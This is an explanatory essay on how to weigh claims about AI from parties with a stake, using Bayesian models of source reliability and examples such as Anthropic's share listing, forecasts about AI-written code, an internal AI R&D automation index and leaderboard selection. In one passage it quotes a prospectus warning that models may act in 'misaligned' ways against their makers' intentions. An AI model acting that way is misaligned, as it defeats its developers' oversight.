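# How to weigh evidence from interested parties when revising views about AI developments

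## Who counts as an interested party, and how evidence changes a belief

An interested party is a person or organisation that gains or loses depending on what others believe about the question. This gain or loss is its stake, which may be money, a career, a reputation, a political aim or loyalty to colleagues. Much of what the public knows about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from interested parties. The companies that build the systems also test them and publish the results, and investors, chip makers, campaigners and professional sceptics supply much of the commentary. Readers who accepted all of this evidence would believe contradictions, but they would know very little if they rejected it all, so they have to judge how far each item should change a belief. Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades, because drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs.

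### Conflict of interest as a risk

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies. The committee's *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the person's role obliges them to protect, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. Secondary interests include financial gain, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends or students. The committee considered most of these legitimate, and noted that conflict rules focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it necessarily corrupts more than the others.

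Because this definition requires only a risk, a conflict exists whether or not anybody gives way to it, and saying that a researcher has one does not judge her honesty. The committee also considered two replies that people in this position tend to make. The first is that they would never let money sway them. But outsiders cannot reliably read motives, and the social science that the committee reviewed suggests that even small gifts can influence people who do not notice it. The second, which is better, is that others should judge their results and ignore their finances. The committee answered that many people who depend on a result cannot judge it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. That answer is weaker where outsiders can check the work quickly, which is why it matters so much what sort of material an interested party offers.

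Medical journals take a similar approach. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires authors to declare their ties, even though a tie "does not always indicate" a problem with the paper. Rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs can count as conflicts, as can shares and fees. The editors treat a perceived conflict as no less important than an actual one, but the Institute of Medicine's committee found the distinction between the two confusing because outsiders see only the circumstances. Editors have reason to care about perceptions because they have a journal's reputation to protect, while someone who only wants an accurate belief cares about actual bias and treats the circumstances as evidence of it.

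A conflict of interest arises when someone with a stake in the outcome also has the job of judging impartially. A car salesman has a stake in the sale but no conflict, because nobody trusts him to be impartial about the car. AI developers have a conflict whenever they sell a model and also publish the assessment of whether it is dangerous.

### Who has a stake in beliefs about AI

The sums became unusually visible in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of the stock, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 10% move from that price is therefore worth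 more than $10 billion to each of them. Five companies that design or make chips or run data centres (AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) joined Google's parent in buying another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, so some of its suppliers are also its shareholders. Nvidia is also both an investor in and a supplier to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It committed $30 billion to the company in February 2026 and sells it the chips on which its models run, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026).

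Staff hold shares as well. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of their shares, so an employee who talks about the company's prospects in those months still has most of their holding tied to the share price. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had already cashed out at US$14 billion. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, reported that OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from its employees in August. Someone who has sold shares has less to lose than someone who has not, so it helps to know when a person spoke as well as where they worked.

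Foreign investment adds political interests. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's autumn funding round and that the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI. If a state funds such an investment, its government becomes a part-owner of a company it may also have to regulate.

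| Party | What it stands to gain or lose | Which way the stake pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Revenue, share price, recruits, light regulation | Towards "our models are the most capable" and "our models are safe"; sometimes towards danger, if strict rules would hurt rivals more |
| Employees with equity | Shares, career, loyalty to colleagues | Towards "my employer is ahead and does good"; a wish for standing outside the firm pulls towards candour |
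| Investors | The value of their holdings | Towards fast and profitable progress; towards doubt, if they have bet on a fall or own a rival |
| Chip makers | Orders, and shares in their own customers | Towards "better AI needs ever more computing power" |
| Evaluators that developers pay or admit | Fees, access to unreleased models, standing | Towards mild findings about the firm that lets them in; towards alarm about AI in general, which makes testing look necessary |
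| Safety charities and their donors | Donations, influence, the cause itself | Towards severe and imminent risk; the other way for a donor whose fortune is in AI shares |
| Critics with a public position | Reputation, audience, book sales | Towards whatever they have already said, whether that is "progress has stalled" or "disaster is close" |
| News outlets with licensing deals | Fees from a developer, readers | Towards gentle coverage of the firm that pays; towards drama, which draws readers |
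| Governments | Growth, military advantage, votes, their own holdings | Towards the strength and safety of home companies; towards danger when they want new powers or fear a foreign rival |

The table shows only the direction in which a stake may bias someone, not the strength of the bias, which depends on the person. Some of the stakes that matter are not financial. For example, someone who has built a career on automated tests loses standing if the field decides that those tests don't measure what matters. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers with a technical background tended to value studies of human participants less than their colleagues, and the differences were largely associated with training and familiarity with the methods. The survey does not establish that concern about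 losing standing explains these answers, since people may also choose a method because they have good reason to trust it. The team also recruited mainly through one conference.

Removing the financial interest therefore solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" members can elect a majority of the company's board. Such trustees do not profit from a rising share price, but they may still care about their reputations or about having been right to serve.

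### One party, two directions

Developers are the clearest example of a party with reasons to make AI seem both powerful and safe. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to build the most advanced and capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so it gains when people think its models are powerful. It also gains when people think they are safe. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the brand and predicts that a serious failure would hurt the company through lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers. The two aims can conflict, since stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

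Both pulls are visible in the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic writes of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and suggests that it is best placed to deal with them. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the prospectus's warning that the models may act in "misaligned" ways (against their makers' intentions) and its claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, credited his staff with building "the most capable AI systems" and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

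Knowing that Anthropic has a stake isn't enough to work out which way to correct for it, because a commercial motive can explain opposite claims. A cynic can dismiss a statement that a model is dangerous as advertising, because danger suggests power, and a statement that it is safe as a sales pitch. It is more useful to ask what the company would gain from making this particular claim to this particular audience if the claim were false. For example, investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, which gives the company a reason to disclose them, whereas customers reading a launch announcement mostly want to hear that the product works.

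### Why nobody can simply ignore them

Listening only to people who are not in the table would leave too little evidence about AI. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the technology industry generates and controls the data scientists would need to study its products. The industry's own scientists generally work under secrecy agreements and need approval to publish. Interested parties are also often the best informed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that asbestos companies were among the first to notice what asbestos did to lungs, and that Exxon's scientists made remarkably accurate climate projections from the late 1970s. Both industries kept quiet about what they knew, which is a reason for suspicion, but few outsiders had the same knowledge.

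The leading AI companies are in much the same position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that give assessors more access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with deep access to replace companies "grading their own homework". Several of them work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the audits the paper recommends. So even the case for independent auditing comes partly from people with a stake in it, though that is no reason to reject the proposal.

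### Bayes' rule in odds form

If a reader must use evidence from interested parties, the question becomes how much. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, has a form short enough to use in one's head:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the reader gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the same rule reads:

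P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can finish week-long programming projects without help, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then sees a demonstration and judges that one would appear 80% of the time if the model had the ability and 20% of the time if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by 4 gives even odds, so the probability is now 50%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 claims like this one, 20 are true and 80 are false. A demonstration appears for 16 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones, so half of the claims with a demonstration are true.

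Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing, however vivid it is. The starting point matters as much as the evidence, so a reader who began at 2% would reach only about 7.5% after the same demonstration. A second item with a ratio of 4 would take the first reader from 50% to 80%, but only if it is independent of the first. Two newspaper stories rewritten from one press release count as roughly one item. The 80% and 20% that give the ratio of 4 are judgements the formula does not supply, and most disagreements will be about them.

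A stake raises the second of those two figures, the probability that the source makes a favourable statement when the claim is false. The size of the increase depends on the source's reliability, meaning the probability that what it says depends on the truth and not on its stake. As reliability falls, the ratio approaches 1. It does not ordinarily fall below 1, because the source would then have to make the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. So "they would say that, wouldn't they" is a reason to stay near one's prior, though people often mistake it for a reason to believe the opposite.

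### Five kinds of material

A source's interest matters more when the reader has to take more on trust. One document usually mixes several kinds of material (Anthropic's prospectus contains financial accounts, promises and expectations about growth), so readers have to assess each claim separately.

An argument needs the least trust, because a reader can check whether its conclusion follows from its premises, whoever wrote it. If someone argues that companies in a race will cut their testing short, owning shares in a rival doesn't make the reasoning any better or worse. But the premises are often factual claims that the reader cannot check and has to take on trust.

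A checkable object is something outsiders can examine, such as a proof that a computer program can verify line by line, published code, or a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Until someone competent has examined it, it is closer to a promise. After that, the maker's stake matters little in judging whether it works, though the maker still chose what to show.

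A reader who relies on a measurement also relies on whoever took it and on their choices about what to count. Anthropic's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 show both an operating profit of $974 million and a net loss of $66.3 billion. According to The Tech Portal, the net loss for the first nine months of the year, which include that quarter, mainly reflects a non-cash charge on loans that convert into shares. Someone could accurately quote the profit to present the company as thriving, or the loss to present it as losing large sums. People who report AI test scores have similar room to choose the settings, the number of attempts and which tests to publish.

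Testimony is a person's word about what they saw, did or intend. For example, unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's valuation was $1.25 trillion, and Nairametrics repeated the figure. A reader has to trust the unnamed people and both publications, and cannot find out what the unnamed people gain from a high figure. Amodei's promise on listing day not to give in to business pressure is testimony about his own future conduct, which even an honest person can predict wrongly.

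Readers can't check a forecast against the outcome until its date arrives. Around the time of Anthropic's listing, Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, Melius Research set a two-year target of $155, and the investment bank Needham set a target of $150. A fair value today and a price in two years are different quantities, so the figures don't clearly contradict each other, and it will be hard to hold anyone to them. Until a forecast's date arrives, readers can judge it by the forecaster's past record and any argument given for it.

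## How far a claim should move you when the speaker gains from it

Suppose a company announces that its new model can do a week's programming without help, but publishes no test, code or method. Readers have only the company's word, and they can't work out a likelihood ratio until they estimate how much the company's stake raises the chance that it would make this claim if the claim were false.

### A source that may ignore the truth

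The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Bayesian epistemology*, proposed a simple model of a source that the hearer knows little about. With probability r, the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise it says "yes" with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. A source that answers as if by coin toss has an a of 0.5, while a company that would praise its product regardless of quality has an a of 1. A reader can therefore use a to represent how strongly a speaker's stake inclines them to make the claim.

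If the claim is true, a "yes" can come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happens to say it. If the claim is false, it can come only from an unreliable source. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a "yes":

[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

When r is 0.5, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3 if a is 0.5, and 1/0.5 = 2 if a is 1. The table gives the ratio for other values of r. Its last column shows where a reader who starts at 20% should end up after a "yes" from a source that would always say "yes" when unreliable.

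| r | Ratio when a = 0.5 | Ratio when a = 1 | New belief when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 10 | 71% |

Reliability, r, affects the ratio much more than a does. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 at most halves the ratio, whereas raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by at least five. Readers will therefore usually learn more from a speaker's past accuracy than from the size of their shareholding. A stake can also lower r, for example by leading a company to stop looking for results it would dislike.

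The discount is total only when r is 0, meaning the party would have said the same thing whatever the facts. Few parties are in that position for long, because customers find out whether a product works, rivals test it, and investors sue over false statements. These pressures are weaker for vague claims and claims about things nobody outside the company can see, so r should be lower for those claims, but it is seldom 0.

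The model is crude because it assumes that reliable sources never make mistakes, when even a sincere engineer can misread a test. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, which takes the same approach, describes a partly reliable source as somewhere between a randomiser and a truth-teller. A reader can allow for honest error by giving a lower r to people who are sincere but often wrong.

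### Belief in the claim and trust in the speaker

A "yes" should also change how much the hearer trusts the speaker. Suppose a source is reliable half the time and says "yes" to everything the other half, and it is asked about 100 claims, each with a 20% chance of being true. When it is reliable, it says "yes" to 10 true claims and "no" to 40 false ones. When it isn't, it says "yes" to all 50. Of the 60 "yes" answers, 20 are correct and 10 come from a reliable source. Someone who hears a "yes" should therefore raise their belief in the claim from 20% to 33% and lower their trust in the source from 50% to 17%.

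People often come away from a claim believing it more but trusting the speaker less. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You might think it very slightly more likely than before, but you would certainly think less of the person as a source.

In this model, a "yes" raises trust in a source only if the claim was already more probable than a, the chance that an unreliable source would say "yes". A party with an a of 1 therefore cannot earn any trust by saying "yes". Repeating the claim doesn't help, because reliable and unreliable sources would both repeat it, so ten interviews in which the same chief executive makes the same claim count as one. A "no" from such a party would raise trust, because only a reliable source would give it, and this is why statements against interest carry weight.

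A dramatic announcement is also more suspicious when honest sources rarely have one to make. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) compares two text messages asking for money. If the message comes from a relative, we worry about the relative, but if it comes from an acquaintance, we suspect a scam. Suppose relatives ask 80% of the time when they need money and 8% of the time when they don't, while acquaintances ask 1% and 0.1% of the time. In both cases, a request is 10 times as likely when the person needs money as when they don't. With a 1% chance that the sender is a scammer, who always asks, that ratio falls to about 9 for the relative and 1.8 for the acquaintance. Claims of extraordinary AI results resemble the acquaintance's message because honest companies rarely have such results to report. If even a small proportion of companies would claim them regardless, the claim loses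 most of its weight as evidence.

Lowering trust this way risks ignoring a good source. The hearer in the earlier example now gives the source an r of 0.17, so its next "yes", on some other question, has a ratio of only 1.2, even if its first claim was true. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) warns that repeated updates like this can leave a learner trusting only the sources that support what they already accept. The remedy is to revise trust according to how claims turn out, wherever possible, and less according to whether they sounded right at the time.

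### What a hired arguer's case is worth

Most interested parties give reasons for their claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, argued in his essay *The Bottom Line* that these reasons add nothing if the conclusion came first. He imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer works for whichever box's owner pays him more, writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, and then fills the space above with signs that favour box B. Nothing he adds can make the conclusion more accurate, because he has already written it. An honest inquirer lists the signs for both boxes first, so her conclusion depends on the signs and, through them, on where the diamond is.

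In the model, the arguer's conclusion has an r of 0 and shows only who paid. But dkl9 (2023) replied in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing case takes some work to make, and that an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one for many false claims. A convincing case is therefore more likely when the claim is true. Suppose a well-funded company could produce a convincing case for 90% of true claims of some kind and 60% of false ones. A convincing case then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises a 20% belief to 27%. If the company can manage only a poor case, the ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the belief falls from 20% to 6%.

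Both points can be right, because Yudkowsky is assessing the conclusion and dkl9 is assessing the quality of the case. Yudkowsky allows that owners might bid more when they think there is a better case for their box, which would give the bottom line some value as evidence. In practice, how far a case should move you depends on how easy it would be to make a convincing one for a false claim of that kind. This is fairly easy if the company holds all the data and chooses what to release, and much harder if anyone can try the product. dkl9 adds that people who can easily find convincing arguments for false claims are "convinced by the wrong things".

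Yudkowsky meant his essay mainly as a warning about one's own reasoning. He pointed out that calling an opponent a clever arguer is itself a clever argument if the purpose is to keep one's original beliefs.

### Estimating reliability from past forecasts

A reader can use the model to estimate r from a party's record. Over many settled questions, the party will have said "yes" to a share r + (1 − r)a of the claims that turned out true and (1 − r)a of those that turned out false. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves r. For example, if a company announced success on 9 of the 10 targets it met and on 6 of the 10 it missed, r is 0.3 and its next announcement has a ratio of 1.5. Someone who looked only at the targets it met would have thought it very reliable. When a party always says "yes", only its false claims give information about its reliability.

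Few executives give the dates and numbers that such a record needs. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project "in the next year probably", according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Outsiders would struggle to score this prediction because it contains two hedges and covers a single project.

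In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and that after a year it "may" be writing practically all of it. A picture caption in Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, omitted the "may" and reported him as saying that AI *would* write all code by the following year.

Six months later, the forecast had not come true across the industry, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* noted. Journalists at The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, which gave the forecast an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code. How far to trust an AI system as a grader is a separate problem. A little over seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied a more generous test, looking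 only at Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that the company's staff merged into shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei had meanwhile said in an interview that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly.

His forecast later came closer to being true. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to it in March 2026 expecting to find it laughable, but conceded that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code by then. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's own figure for Claude's share of its code in June 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives a figure of more than 90% for September, from the company's filing for its share listing. So even for Anthropic's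 own code, the forecast seems to have been right about the direction but roughly a year too early. Redwood Research, which had criticised the forecast, guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months, which was probably a little too early as well.

One miss like this should lower trust in Amodei's forecasts only moderately. Redwood Research read his forecast as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss such forecasts 35% of the time. If a habitual optimist would miss 80% of them, the miss is about 0.44 times as likely (0.35/0.8) from a well-calibrated forecaster as from an optimist. Someone who started out thinking Amodei was equally likely to be either should now put the chance that he is well calibrated at about 30%. For his next forecast, it makes more sense to push back the date than to assume that nothing will happen.

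Redwood Research was more troubled by his claim that the forecast had come true. He had an incentive to imply both that he was right and that progress was fast, and he did not clearly correct the journalists who repeated the claim. Redwood concluded that readers should put little trust in his off-the-cuff remarks about such figures. It still believed precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. Readers can therefore need different values of r for the same company's interviews and technical documents.

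Anthropic has also revised its claims downwards, which a company with an r of 0 and an a of 1 would not have done. The Decoder reported that the company cut its productivity forecasts roughly in half after analysing how often Claude failed at tasks, using two million conversations and transcripts from November 2025.

People with less to gain have erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, judged in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that staff at the testing organisation METR had not expected AI to speed up its own development substantially, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,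 in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He also points out that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was fast. The episode supports a view thezvi had already taken publicly, but he is right that insiders have information as well as a stake. A reader who had corrected for their stake and ignored their information would have ended up further from the truth.

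### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figures use a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. None of the work was at AL5, but over 90% was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI did at least large portions of it under close human direction.

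Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. So Anthropic both chose the tasks and made the model that rated them.

Anthropic also had a motive to report a high number. Two months before its shares began trading, a rising index supported what it was telling investors. Business Standard quotes the filing's claim that using Claude internally is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". It is therefore reasonable to set *a* at 1. But the claim was specific and its method was described, and Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, which makes a false one harder to sustain. With an *r* of 0.7, the ratio is 3.3,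 so someone who had thought it 30% likely that Claude led a quarter of the work should now think it 59% likely. A different *r* would give a different answer, but leaving the belief unchanged is hard to justify.

The index is much weaker evidence of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes separate metrics for the extent of automation and its effect on progress, and some arithmetic shows why both are necessary. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into it because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. But if AI made 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast, the overall pace would double. Both calculations treat the percentages as shares of working time,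 which a count of tasks doesn't guarantee. The index is therefore consistent with either a modest acceleration or a doubling.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company's statements about this were more cautious than the index might suggest. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. On 9 November, the card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a filing the next day said the company *had* met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the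 card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

Both documents are hard to correct for the company's stake, because a doubling would appeal to investors but also draw attention from regulators and anyone worried about losing control of AI. So there is no obvious value of *a* for a "yes", and a "no" isn't clearly a statement against interest.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on 11 weeks of investigation by METR staff with access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the main finding, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capabilities index had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed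 most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic had the right to redact the post and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the conclusion only in part.

In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic's caution in September and early November made it late to recognise the doubling, whereas one would expect a company promoting its shares to make the opposite error.

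The more flattering numbers are poor guides to the pace. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, and the company said in its filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. The staff may well have been sincere. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI was speeding up its research but that it was hard to say by exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

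On these figures, Anthropic's progress has very likely accelerated, since even the bottom of METR's interval is 1.5. The chance that the pace has fully doubled is close to even, and the chance that AI alone has doubled it is lower. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra 0.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.45, close to the figure in Anthropic's September system card.

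## Selected evidence and what silence shows

An interested party can mislead people just by choosing which true things to tell them. Evidence is filtered when it is true but reaches the reader only because someone chose to pass it on. Most of what a company announces about its own product, and most of what its critics publish, is filtered this way.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky returns to his clever arguer, a man hired to sell box B, who this time may say only true things but can leave facts out. The arguer points out that box B has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. If the listener treated each such fact as though she had found it herself, he could make her believe almost anything by omitting the signs that favour box A. But she has also learned that a man hired to sell box B reported this sign and no others, and he would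 presumably have mentioned better ones if he had them.

Yudkowsky's second example, a coin, allows some arithmetic. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads now depends on how the speaker chose what to announce:

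- If she had decided beforehand to report those three tosses whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds and the probability is 89%.
- If she picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59%, because even a coin that favours tails would let her do this about 70% of the time.
- If she always reports every head, the other seven tosses were tails and the probability is 6%.

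The announcement is true in all three cases, so a reader has to guess how the speaker chose what to announce. The speaker's stake in the outcome is often the best clue.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome fact as filtered. Someone who is annoyed by a contrary argument usually knows the subject and probably already knows the best evidence for their own side. They have no reason to suppose that more of it is hidden, so the contrary evidence still counts. Suspicion is more appropriate when someone first hears about a question, and only from one side.

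### Picking the best of many results

A party with many results to choose from will nearly always have a favourable one to show. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured how well 414 students at two New York universities allowed for this. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn 45% of the balls carried the letter A, and in the yellow urn 10% did. A sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to a receiver but could not fake any. The receiver then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

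If the sender has only one ball and shows an A, the urn is red with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If she has N balls and shows the best one, the receiver should ask how likely it was that there would be at least one A among them:

likelihood ratio of an A = (1 − 0.55^N) / (1 − 0.9^N)

With 10 balls, the ratio is about 1.5 and the probability is 60%. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn will nearly always yield an A, so the ratio is almost exactly 1 and the receiver should stay at 50%.

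The receivers' average guess after seeing an A was 82% when the sender had one ball and 64% when she had 50. They understood that the sender was choosing but didn't correct for it enough. The right answer with 50 balls was slightly above 50%, because some senders refused to show a misleading A even though refusing cost them money. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. Such senders are one reason not to treat every selected result as worthless, but receivers were still too optimistic on average, even given what senders actually did.

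These receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had. Someone reading a launch announcement seldom knows how many tests the company ran, so their problem is harder. Forcing companies to publish something would not necessarily help. When senders could show one ball, they did so 66% of the time if they had only one, and every time if they had 10 or 50. Requiring them to show one would therefore have changed nothing when they had 10 or 50, which is when selection was worst.

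AI developers have had a similar choice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site publicly ranks models based on these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large developers could privately test many variants there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

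If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score should be about two standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 10 points, choosing the highest-scoring variant adds about 20 points without any improvement in the model. A developer that submits only one model doesn't get this advantage. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, which ended up several places apart, so luck does affect the ranking.

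This calculation attributes the whole gain to luck, which is too harsh if the variants really differ. A developer that tries 27 versions may well find one that voters prefer, and new votes will gradually remove the lucky part of its score. But customers benefit only if they get the same version. The Llama 4 model that reached second place was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that Meta released for download came 32nd when the site tested it.

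*The Leaderboard Illusion* had several co-authors at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same ranking and would gain from stricter rules. The site's organisers also had a stake, since they depended on developers to supply models. They replied that nobody was treated unfairly just because another developer chose to submit more models, which doesn't answer the objection about picking the best score. They tightened their rules after the Llama 4 episode and agreed to change how they select models for comparison, but private testing continued. In August 2025 visitors were voting on an image model called "nano-banana" before Google confirmed that the model was its own. The site has since become a company that has outside investors and sells evaluations to developers. A score based on votes cast after a model's release deserves more weight than one from the day of the launch, and more still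 if the developer discloses how many variants it tried.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that selective reporting should defeat itself, Grossman in *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* and Milgrom in *Good news and bad news*. In a simple example, firms sell products with a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common. Each firm knows its own product's quality and can prove it at no cost.

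1. If every firm stays silent, customers assume the average, 3. Firms with a 4 or 5 lose by this, so they publish.
2. Customers now know that a silent firm has a 1, 2 or 3, and assume 2. Firms with a 3 therefore publish.
3. The firms still silent have a 1 or 2, so customers assume 1.5, and firms with a 2 publish.
4. Only the firms with a 1 are left. They gain nothing by publishing, and customers correctly take their silence to mean the worst.

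Economists call this unravelling. If it always worked, readers would need no disclosure laws and could treat every missing result as the worst possible one. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that unravelling is often far from complete in real markets. Many restaurants did not display their hygiene grades until the law required it, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

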